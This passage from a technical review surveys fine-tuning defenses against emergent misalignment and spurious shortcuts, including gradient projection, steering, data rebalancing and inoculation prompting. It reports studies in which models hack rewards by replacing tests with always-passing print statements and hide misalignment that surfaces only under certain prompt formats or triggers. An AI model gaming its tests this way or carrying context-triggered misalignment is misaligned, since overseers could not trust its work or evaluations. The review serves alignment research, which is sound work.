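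Such a narrow constraint should interfere little with learning the task. If the task's average gradient spreads evenly over $r_T$ directions, the projection removes at most about $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of it, or a quarter for 16 directions. This estimate relies on the same assumptions as the identification theorem. If they fail, GRASP could block part of the task and leave the shortcut in place. The method also roughly doubles the compute needed for fine-tuning because it trains twice, although the projection itself adds very little.

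### Leakage through the optimizer

The projection is exact only if each update is proportional to the gradient. As with CAFT, the optimizer can tilt the step back toward the blocked direction. These experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose first step for the $g'$ above is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has a component of $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ along $uv^\top$.

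LoRA is a second source of leakage. It trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product $BA$ is the weight change $\Delta W$. Even under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, a projected gradient $g'$ changes $BA$ by about $-\eta\,(g'A^\top A + BB^\top g')$, and neither term has to be perpendicular to $uv^\top$.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the total leakage in a finished 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each of the 196 matrices, they divided $|u^\top \Delta W\,v|$ by the overall size of $\Delta W$. The ratio averaged 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP, a 49-fold reduction. The median fell 93-fold, and the highest ratio for any matrix after GRASP was 0.061. The optimizer therefore put back very little of what the projection removed. But the ratio only covers the direction GRASP blocked, so it would not detect a model that had learned the same persona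 along another direction.

### Three tests

Only the first of the three tests used a large model.

| Training data | Model size | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 32 billion | Misaligned answers elsewhere (%) | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| | | Task score (%) | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Bad medical advice | 1.5 billion | Misaligned answers elsewhere (%) | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| | | Adherence to the trained style (0–5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
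| Reddit finance posts | 1.5 billion | Rightward drift on other topics | +0.137 | +0.061 |
| | | Substance of financial advice (0–5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The insecure-code result is the most impressive. GRASP produced no misaligned answers in 800, even on the looser measure that doesn't filter out incoherent text, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.1%. With that sample size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. GRASP needed three passes over the data to reach its task score of 92.3%, compared with about two for ordinary fine-tuning. After two passes GRASP scored 86.2%, between the two versions of CAFT, so its task advantage over CAFT came from the third pass. Misalignment was already zero after two passes and stayed there after the third, whereas a second pass brought it back when the researchers projected along a labelled direction.

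On bad medical advice, GRASP's misalignment rate was 0.5% (roughly 4 answers), between the earlier results for ablating a direction in the activations during training (1.3%, or 10 answers) and at inference (0.3%, or 2 answers). GRASP clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning, which gave about 22 misaligned answers, but its advantage over ablation during training could easily be chance. It also caused few refusals, 10 in 800 questions compared with 65 for ablation at inference.

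The comparison with activation ablation also does not isolate the effect of where to intervene, because GRASP constrained matrices in all 28 layers while the activation method covered 10. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same layers.

For the political test, GPT-4o labeled the political lean of 16,358 documents from Reddit finance forums. The researchers trained the model on 2,385 right-leaning documents and 1,022 neutral ones, then asked it to continue 600 prompts about topics such as immigration and gun control. On a scale where 0 is left and 1 is right, the original model scored 0.336, the ordinary fine-tune 0.473 and GRASP 0.397. GRASP removed a little over half of the rightward shift.

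Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take the better financial advice as evidence that GRASP protects the task. But the original model scored 1.69 for substance, so fine-tuning on these posts made its advice much worse, and GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The projection would produce the same result if it only made the model learn less from casual Reddit posts. The original model was better on both measures, so this is a poor test of whether GRASP preserves useful learning.

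The researchers did not compare GRASP with data repair. They had political labels for every document and had skewed the training set on purpose, so they could have trained another model on a balanced set. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether removing half the drift is a good result.

### Projecting activations and projecting gradients

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the two kinds of projection on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and got nearly the opposite result. Nadaf ran the original model on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the two sets of activations gave a small set of persona directions.

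Projecting these directions out of the activations while the model trained on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Projecting the persona directions out of the weight gradients had no effect at all, with 26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7% without the projection. (The gradient runs trained fewer matrices, so each result has its own baseline.)

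The activation method succeeded, but adherence to the narrow behavior in the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000, while the gradient method kept it at 0.819. Part of this drop comes from how Nadaf measured adherence. The trained behavior was itself bad advice, and Nadaf scored adherence and alignment from the same rating, so a model that gives only well-aligned answers has to score zero on adherence.

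One likely reason gradient projection failed is that it only stops a matrix from writing directly along the persona directions. The matrix can still write something else that later layers turn into the persona, whereas activation projection removes the persona at the treated layer wherever it came from. Nadaf's measurements of the weights fit this explanation. The persona directions overlapped only about as much as expected by chance with the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights to produce misalignment. Those changes were concentrated in other directions, which Nadaf found by examining models that were already misaligned.

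GRASP also takes its directions from weight changes, so Nadaf's null result doesn't directly contradict it. In a test closer to GRASP, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from writing into that second set of directions, and misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The constraint also made the model worse at portraying a bad character on request, while a random constraint did not. That test still differs from GRASP in an important way, because Nadaf used directions shared by several earlier fine-tunes and GRASP finds a separate pair for each matrix from the data at hand. But GRASP's perfect score on insecure code comes from one set of experiments and needs replication before anyone relies on it.

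Persona-orthogonal fine-tuning is Drake and Eberstadt's version of CAFT, described earlier. Despite its name, it blocks a single persona direction in the activations and does not constrain the weights. They recommend it only for data like the insecure code, where no example states a harmful intention, because steering away from the persona backfired on openly harmful medical advice.

They also found that the type of weight update can matter more than any of these projections. Training on the same insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They argue that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate solution for the coding task, so it uses the persona the model already has. Full fine-tuning did not protect against bad medical advice, which still produced about 22% misaligned answers. It also needs far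 more memory than LoRA, and they compared the two methods almost entirely on one family of models. Still, all three GRASP experiments used LoRA, so LoRA may cause part of the problem that GRASP solves.

### Adding the unwanted direction during training

Preventative steering does the reverse of ablation. Researchers add the unwanted direction during training, then stop adding it when training ends. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits.

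Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how to obtain one. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one that brings out a trait such as flattery and one that suppresses it. The target model answers questions under both. The persona vector $v$ is the labelled mean difference between the answers that show the trait and those that do not. During fine-tuning, each activation $h$ at a chosen layer becomes

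$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. Lambert's explanation is that the added vector already supplies the shift the data require, so the weights don't have to learn it.

To see what this predicts, suppose the training answers fit best when the total strength along $v$ is 3, and the original model's strength is 0. Ordinary training raises the model's own strength to 3. If researchers add 3 during training, the model's own strength stays at 0, so the total returns to 0 when they stop. If they add 5, training lowers the model's own strength to −2. If the model already had the trait at strength 3, adding 3 makes training lower it to 0. Preventative steering could therefore remove a trait the model had before, which neither CAFT nor GRASP is designed to do.

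In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on malicious answers and had another model score the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. At $\epsilon = 2$, the training signal along the evil direction changed sign and pushed the activations away from the trait. After training, with the added vector removed, the activations lay further from the trait than in the original model. When they started from a model they had already made malicious, further training with steering left its score 61 points lower than further training without it. A random vector of the same size gave almost no protection.

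The same experiments show that supplying the shift is only part of the explanation. If the vector only accounted for the malicious content, adding it should lower the training loss. The loss did fall for $\epsilon$ up to 1, but at $\epsilon = 2$ it was higher than with no vector. The defense kept improving even when researchers added more of the trait than was needed to fit the data, with evil scores falling from 63.3 at $\epsilon = 1$ to 33.3 at $\epsilon = 2$ and 2.8 at $\epsilon = 9$.

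Grant and colleagues then changed the gradient directly, without adding anything to the activations. Removing its component along the evil direction at every layer lowered the score only from 90.0 to 89.6. Forcing the component to point away from the trait lowered the score to 0.5, but training this way for more than one pass over the data made the model incoherent. CAFT's projection acts on both the activations and the gradient. If removing the component from the gradient has so little effect here, most of CAFT's effect probably comes from the change to the activations.

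Preventative steering is not very selective. To measure this, the researchers wrote every malicious training answer in capital letters, so the model had one harmful habit and one harmless one to learn. Steering at $\epsilon = 2$ reduced the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but the share of capitals fell too, from 99.4% to 50.8%. Higher strengths nearly eliminated the evil trait and also blocked the capitals. Anyone fine-tuning a model to teach it a useful skill would face the same trade-off.

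How well it works also depends on the trait and the model. For a tendency to make up facts, the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0 on the same model, and from 99.2 to 98.5 on the smaller Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, the training signal already pointed away from the trait before any steering, which the researchers could have taken as a warning. They suggest measuring that signal before training as a quick check, but it isn't reliable, since steering shifted the signal strongly on the larger model and still had little effect.

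A related method, inoculation prompting, replaces the vector with an instruction to show the trait. In Grant and colleagues' main comparison, it prevented the evil trait about as well as steering but did far less to reduce a trait the model already had. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) considers both methods alongside a penalty on how far the fine-tuned model's outputs move from the original's. Developers can use the penalty without knowing what the unwanted trait is, but it also discourages the changes they want.

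The added vector prevents learning only because it is present when training computes the loss. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses steering vectors in reinforcement learning to teach the model a trait. It adds a vector while the model generates answers, then trains the model without the vector to produce the best of those answers. The weights then have to produce the effect that the vector produced before.

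### Pointing vision models at relevant concepts

All these methods need a direction to block or add. For image classifiers, researchers can instead specify which parts of the picture should matter. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, have a language model list visual concepts for each class, such as a long beak for a bird, and a segmentation model find them in each image. They then compute a relevance map $\Phi$, which estimates how much each location $p$ contributed to the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. If $S$ is the set of locations that show a listed concept and $\bar S$ is the rest, the main part of the loss is

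$$-\frac{\lambda_1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \in \bar S}\log(1 - \Phi_p).$$

The first term rewards relevance on the concepts and the second penalizes it everywhere else. Another term keeps the model's predictions close to its original ones, because accuracy drops sharply without it.

Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points for those classes and 8.0 for classes not included in the fine-tuning. In one model, the penalty on irrelevant regions produced most of the gain. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1% to 24.1% with the full loss. It was just as high without the reward for relevant concepts, but reached only 19.1% without the penalty. On drawings and sculptures, however, the reward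 mattered more than the penalty.

Like concept bottleneck probing, this approach needs a list of what is relevant, so nobody has to discover the shortcut first. However, it can only separate features that occupy different parts of the input. It could discourage a classifier from using water to recognize a waterbird. But in the pictures of stars and moons, a map that highlights the star doesn't show whether the network is using its shape or its position. A malicious persona or a political slant is even harder to separate, because it can affect every sentence of a text, leaving no separate region to mask.

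## How training works around a removed feature

Ablating a feature blocks one way of fitting the training data, but the shortcut remains in the data. If the model can represent the shortcut in another way, using it will still lower the loss.

### Finding another route

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code and used their labelled direction for gradient projection. After one pass over the data, 0.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After two passes the rate was 3.3%, close to the 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. When incoherent answers weren't filtered out, the rate rose from 1.0% after one pass to 9.8% after two.

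Their explanation is that the model found new directions in which to encode the persona. This is plausible, but they don't report looking for those directions, and the labelled direction may instead have missed part of the original one. The rate after the first pass may also have been low partly because the model had not yet learned much. Its task score was then 78.8%, reflecting about 72% of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning produced, and it reached 93.6% after the second pass. This can't be the full explanation, because GRASP reached a similar task score with no misaligned answers.

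How much of the problem came back also depends on the measure. The model had returned to about four-fifths of the ordinary rate on the stricter measure but only a sixth on the looser one (9.8% against 59.1%), so by the looser measure the projection was still preventing much of the problem.

To see substitution in the nurse example, suppose the biographies reveal gender through pronouns ($x_2 = 2y$) and more weakly through first names ($x_3 = y/2$), with the profession signal still at $x_1 = y$. Ordinary training from zero gives weights proportional to $(1, 2, 0.5)$, which reach about $(0.19, 0.38, 0.10)$ when the model fits the labels. If researchers block the pronouns, training gives $(0.8, 0, 0.4)$. The weight on first names roughly quadruples because the model now uses them to make up for part of the missing pronoun signal.

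The block still helps in this case. The output for a male nurse rises from $-0.62$ to $0.6$, so the classifier labels him correctly. But if first names were as strong a signal as pronouns, the output would rise only from $-0.78$ to $-0.6$, and the classifier would still label him a professor. The result depends on how much of the shortcut the block leaves behind, which is a reason to remove many latents at once, as SHIFT does.

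Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used reinforcement learning to train two small language models on programming problems and gave them write access to the function that tested their solutions. The models learned to replace the tests with print statements that always pass, a form of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task). With no intervention, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time on held-out problems and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. Wu and Tang then found a direction for taking shortcuts and removed the positive part of the activations along it while the models generated their training answers. The hacking rates fell only to 72.3% and 53.4%.

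Wu and Tang conclude that the parameters could change to bypass the blocked direction, but a simpler explanation is possible. They describe blocking the direction while the models generated answers, whereas CAFT also blocks directions while computing the training loss. Some hacks still got through and earned high rewards, and the updates could have reinforced them using the blocked direction itself.

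Using the same direction to change the reward worked better. Reducing the reward for answers that scored unusually high along it lowered hacking to 24.9% and 15.1%. A penalty from a separate language model, which judged whether each answer looked like a hack, provided most of that benefit without reading any internal features, lowering the rates to 31.6% and 23.6%.

Their experiments also suggest when training will push hardest toward a shortcut. Both models tried to hack from the first steps by rewriting the tests, but their solutions failed the rewritten tests. They went back to solving problems honestly for about 15 steps, got little reward because the problems were hard, and then found a hack that worked. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, though Llama did. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count toward each update, hacking returned sooner.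 If blocked features behave the same way, a block should hold best where the model can easily learn the intended task from the remaining features.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) exploit substitution by ablating a model's known refusal directions during training so that it builds new ones.

A feature can also return to the place it was removed from. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the persona out of a model's weights after training, and none worked. In the clearest case, about 97% of the persona signal re-formed inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. Evidently the rest of the network could still produce the signal.

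### Steering away from the persona

In one set of experiments, subtracting the persona direction during training made misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice. In some runs, they subtracted a multiple of the persona direction from the activations at three layers throughout training, but not during testing. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, over three training runs with 800 answers each.

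| Model | No steering | Persona direction subtracted | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5–19.4 |
| 32 billion parameters | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |

Misalignment rose in all six pairs of runs, and subtracting a random direction never raised it, so the result is specific to the persona direction and probably not chance. The effect of steering strength is less clear. In the smaller model, misalignment in one run went from 24.0% to 37.8% and then to 51.2% as the strength doubled. In the larger model, the single run at half strength produced slightly more misalignment than the run at full strength (33.5% against 31.3%).

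Drake and Eberstadt offer an interpretation of when removing a direction helps. With insecure code, they see the persona as an easy way to lower the loss, so blocking it makes the model learn a dedicated solution for the coding task. With bad medical advice, the harm is explicit in the examples, and they think the persona is one part of a solution spread over many directions. Pushing against it then makes training compensate by moving the model further toward the persona.

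They do have some evidence that the medical solution is spread out. When they kept only the $R$ largest singular components of the weight change from fine-tuning, misalignment climbed gradually as $R$ increased, up to roughly the full rate, so no small set of components was responsible. Ablating the persona direction at inference had also removed only about half of the misalignment.

But subtraction differs from the projection used in CAFT, and this difference may explain the result without assuming distributed solutions. CAFT's projection also removes the part of the gradient along the blocked direction $v$. Subtracting a fixed amount $s$ gives $h' = h - sv$, so the gradient at $h$ equals the gradient at $h'$, including the part along $v$. Training can cancel the subtraction by making the model write more along $v$, and will if that lowers the loss.

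Drake and Eberstadt point out that the arithmetic is the reverse of that in preventative steering. Suppose again that the training answers fit best when the total strength along $v$ is 3. If researchers subtract 2 during training, the model's own strength along $v$ has to rise to 5, and it stays at 5 when they stop subtracting. This would happen with any data that the trait helps to fit, whether the persona is a shortcut or part of something larger.

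The proposed condition rests mainly on comparing this experiment with the earlier one on insecure code, but they differ in at least three ways. This experiment used medical advice, subtraction and full fine-tuning, while the earlier one used code, projection and LoRA. Other results suggest that the choice between subtraction and projection matters more than the data. Nadaf, and separately Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, projected directions out of the activations during training on openly harmful advice, and misalignment fell in both studies. Both seem to have used LoRA, however, so projection might still backfire under full fine-tuning. Until someone tests that, projecting a direction out looks safer than subtracting it.

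Even if the condition is right, it is hard to apply in advance. How harmful the training examples look is a poor guide, because advice about extreme sports was rated the most explicitly harmful of four datasets and produced less misalignment than medical or financial advice. Drake and Eberstadt suggest using the slope of the loss along the persona direction instead. In the fully fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models, this slope put the four datasets in the right order:

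| Training data | Size of the slope | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4 |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7 |

That is encouraging, but it rests on only four points, with one training run for each combination of dataset and starting model, and Drake and Eberstadt call the test tentative. The slope for medical advice in the 7-billion-parameter model was only 0.013, even though steering away did the most damage there. Slopes from models of different sizes aren't directly comparable, however, because their activations have different scales. I doubt developers can rely on this test yet.

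### Removing information the task needs

Removing a feature may do harm even when training cannot work around the removal, because the model may need that feature for something else. FIND encountered this problem with features that responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women.

How much blocking one feature damages another depends partly on the angle between their directions. Suppose the direction for profession and the blocked direction $v$ both have length one and their dot product is 0.6. Projecting out $v$ leaves 64% of the profession signal along its own direction. If the model trains with the block in place, it can compensate with larger weights. If the block starts only at inference, the later layers receive a weaker signal than they learned to use. If the dot product is 1, the two directions are identical, and training cannot recover the profession signal from that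 layer.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* quantifies this kind of damage in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers asked the model to assign a gender or race to 400 names, which requires demographic knowledge, and then to 41 professions, where any strong preference is a stereotype. They measured stereotyping as the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the model's answers and an even split. They then set 100 latents per layer to zero, chosen either by estimated effect on the output or by correlation with the demographic label.

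Gender was fairly easy to separate from other features, but race was more entangled with them. Removing the latents with the largest effect on the gender of names reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. Removing the corresponding latents for race reduced stereotyping by 34.2% but lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. Removing a set chosen by correlation on the race and profession task lowered accuracy by 14.5% and barely reduced the stereotypes. Removing only the latents chosen by both methods preserved accuracy on names but could increase race stereotyping by more than 95%.

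The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. After the race ablation, answers about engineers, developers and sheriffs moved closer to an even split, while answers about janitors and carpenters moved further from it.

Education gives the clearest example of lost signal. Professions differ in the qualifications they require, so the researchers compared the model's answers with US labor statistics instead of an even split. Removing the latents with the largest effect increased the distance from those statistics by 75.5%. The model then answered "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession, although it had previously given a range of answers for teachers and mostly "Master's" for counselors. The researchers call this prior collapse, because the ablation removed what the model used to tell professions apart and left it with the most common answer. Removing latents chosen by correlation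 instead reduced the distance by 30.7%.

The successful results for race and gender also need some caution. Many of the latents responded to formal writing, technical terms and academic language rather than to gender or race themselves. The researchers think these serve as proxies for competence, which would explain why removing them weakens stereotypes about professions but leaves knowledge of names intact. But a model presumably uses features for technical language in many other tasks, and measuring accuracy on names would not reveal damage to those tasks. A model whose predictions had all become less certain would also produce an even split.

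All these ablations took place at inference, so the model could not adapt to them. Training with the same latents blocked might recover some of the lost accuracy, as refitting did for the biography classifier. The model might also relearn the stereotypes from the information that remained.

### Do directions found before training stay valid?

CAFT and GRASP both fix their directions before the blocked fine-tune begins. If the model's representation of a concept rotates during training, a fixed block gradually stops matching it. The usual measure of rotation is the cosine between the old direction and the new one, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the cosine is $c$, projecting out the old direction leaves a fraction

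$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

of the length of the new one. A cosine of 0.99 leaves 14%, and a cosine of 0.45 leaves 89%.

Two measurements from 2026 fall at almost exactly these values. Wu and Tang extracted directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated before and after reinforcement learning. The cosine between the before and after directions was at least 0.99 for all three concepts, whether or not the model had learned to hack. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. The direction separating reasoning questions from factual ones had an average cosine of only 0.453 between the two models across their 28 layers, and a second way of estimating the direction gave 0.445.

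Both studies used GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones, but they studied quite different concepts. Wu and Tang used pairs of short sentences that differed only in the concept of interest, while Nabi compared math problems with trivia questions. A classifier using only the words in the problems and questions separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.991), so Nabi's direction may have more to do with topic than with reasoning. Nabi also used a trained model that someone else had released, and other differences between the two models could account for part of the rotation.

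Neither result settles the matter for the other kinds of direction that researchers block. The sentences that Wu and Tang used had nothing to do with programming, so a stable direction for them doesn't guarantee that the model represents its own hacks stably. Nabi does show that a concept can remain easy to read while its direction changes. Classifiers fitted before and after training both separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Developers who want to know whether an old direction still works therefore have to test that direction itself, because refitting a classifier would hide the change.

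The type of training also seems to matter. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked directions for seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards largely preserved these directions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, shifted several of them and made the concepts harder to separate. The shifts correlated strongly with changes in the model's behavior. They are a concern for CAFT and GRASP because the experiments on both methods used supervised fine-tuning.

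Directions are even less stable during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy could already be distinguished in the earliest checkpoints, but kept changing until late in pretraining. Blocking a trait from the start would probably require updating its direction along the way.

Directions also vary between fine-tunes of the same model. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the persona direction separately from several runs on the same insecure code, and the cosines between runs were 0.75–0.84 after they corrected for directions in which all activations vary a lot. The cosine between the insecure-code and medical-advice directions was only 0.27. Removing the code model's direction from the medical-advice model did not reduce misalignment, although removing the medical-advice model's own direction halved it. By contrast,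 the 20 latents that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized worked across six datasets, perhaps because a group of latents covers more of what the personas share than one direction does.

These cosines all come from models that trained without the direction blocked. In ordinary training, moving a concept away from its old direction doesn't particularly help lower the loss, but when that direction is blocked, representing the shortcut elsewhere can. Blocking a direction could therefore fail even if the direction barely moves in ordinary training. The shortcut direction that Wu and Tang removed during generation had barely moved in their ordinary runs, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 72.3% of the time.

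## What repairing the data achieves and what it leaves behind

Repairing the data removes the correlation that makes a shortcut useful. Ablation leaves that correlation in the data, so the model can still learn to exploit it through other features. If half the nurses in the training biographies are men, gender no longer predicts the profession, however the model represents gender.

One way to repair the data is to delete the misleading text, which worked as well as ablation on the biographies but mostly did worse on the clinical notes. More common methods leave every example unchanged but change how much each one counts.

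### Balancing and reweighting groups

These methods divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. There are three simple ways to balance the groups. Subsetting discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. Upsampling draws from every group equally often, which repeats the rare examples. Upweighting multiplies the loss on rare groups. In Waterbirds, where the smallest of the four groups has 56 of the 4,795 images, subsetting would leave 224 images, less than 5% of the data. Upweighting would keep all 4,795 but count each of the 56 about 21 times.

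In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which doesn't fix the weights in advance. It minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Like simple balancing, it needs a group label for every training example.

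Last-layer retraining, which dates from 2022, needs far fewer group labels. Researchers train a network as usual, then replace its final linear layer with one fitted to held-out data. In the original version, deep feature reweighting, the held-out set contains equal numbers from every group, and only that set needs group labels. This resembles SHIFT's refitting step but uses balanced data instead of ablation.

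These methods still perform fairly well. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested group DRO on census records after a shift in the education attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with group DRO. The paper's own method reached 61%, but its error margin overlaps with group DRO's. Ordinary training also still leaves plenty to correct, with worst-group accuracy ranging from 35.0% to 82.1% across nine benchmarks in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025).

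Some researchers had found that last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set, which would mean it takes little extra work. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason, but in their experiments retraining helped when the held-out set had a better group balance than the training set and not when the balance was the same. The experiments also didn't support their first hypothesis, that a network's features behave differently on held-out data.

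Some methods improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ evens out the classes and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Suppose a biased classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for female nurses and 0.1 for male nurses. With $\gamma = 4$, each man counts $e^{3.2} \approx 24.5$ times as much as each woman. If 5 of 100 held-out nurses are men, they then supply 56% of the total weight for nurses.

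None of these methods works when the correlation is total, as in the original biographies of professors and nurses. Two of the four groups are empty, so subsetting would leave no data, and there are no male nurses to upweight. Group DRO can only compare the groups present in the data, and in the two-feature example the weights $(0, \tfrac12)$, which use gender alone, already give zero loss on both female nurses and male professors. Last-layer retraining needs some male nurses in the held-out set, and automatic reweighting needs some that the model misclassifies.

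Last-layer retraining also depends on the network having already learned the intended feature, because the new layer can only use features the earlier layers compute.

Researchers often need group labels for tuning as well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, follows earlier work in choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels. Giving more weight to the 56 images in the minority group of Waterbirds also doesn't add any species to them. When the same paper changed the mix of species within that group, most methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

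### Benign data can hide misalignment

Mixing good examples in with the flawed ones is an easy way to repair a language model's training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this can make a model look repaired when it isn't.

They mixed the insecure-code data with ordinary chat conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. One condition had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). In the other, a system prompt instructed the model to write its answer inside a Python string, which resembles the format of the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over at least three training runs.

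| Model | Share of insecure code | No system prompt | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer using only the standard questions would have found almost nothing wrong with GPT-4o, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. Under the Python format, reducing that share to 20% barely lowered the rate of misaligned answers. The answers were still broadly misaligned, with harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming.

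Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning can lower the loss by changing the model's behavior in general or only in certain contexts. Benign data discourages the general change but not the contextual one. In this mixture, every insecure answer follows a coding prompt and every good answer follows a chat prompt, so the repair creates a new spurious correlation between prompt format and misbehavior.

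In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. Of these, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Benign training after the insecure code left much less misalignment. After 10,000 benign conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python format, about ten times its rate without that format. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Anthropic researchers had found that more misalignment remained in a more realistic setting, where a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and then received safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared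 from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

On ordinary tests, almost any benign training seems to repair a misaligned model. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) further trained a version of GPT-4.1 that averaged 0.49 on four measures of misalignment. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions or recognizing its own writing lowered this to 0.05–0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. The order matters, however. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct became more misaligned when they trained it on correct advice and then risky financial advice than when they trained it on the risky advice alone.

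The educational framing was also a less complete repair than it first seemed. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with that framing gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned a legitimate purpose and preparing materials for a class. The rate was 0.3% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the same prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

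Inoculation prompting gives every training example an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior. The instruction explains the behavior, so the model can fit the data without changing how it acts when the instruction is absent. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This prevented misalignment on the standard questions, but with some system prompts at test time, up to 31% of answers were misaligned. Even harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest, could cause misaligned answers. These instructions did not have that effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

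The triggers can be hard to predict. In another experiment, 90 examples in the training data led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers when prompted with a particular format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this when there was no system prompt. Restoring the training instruction, though, raised the rate to almost 100%, and the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger.

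Anthropic researchers reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. That training differs from these experiments because the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences in supervised fine-tuning on deliberately wrong trivia answers:

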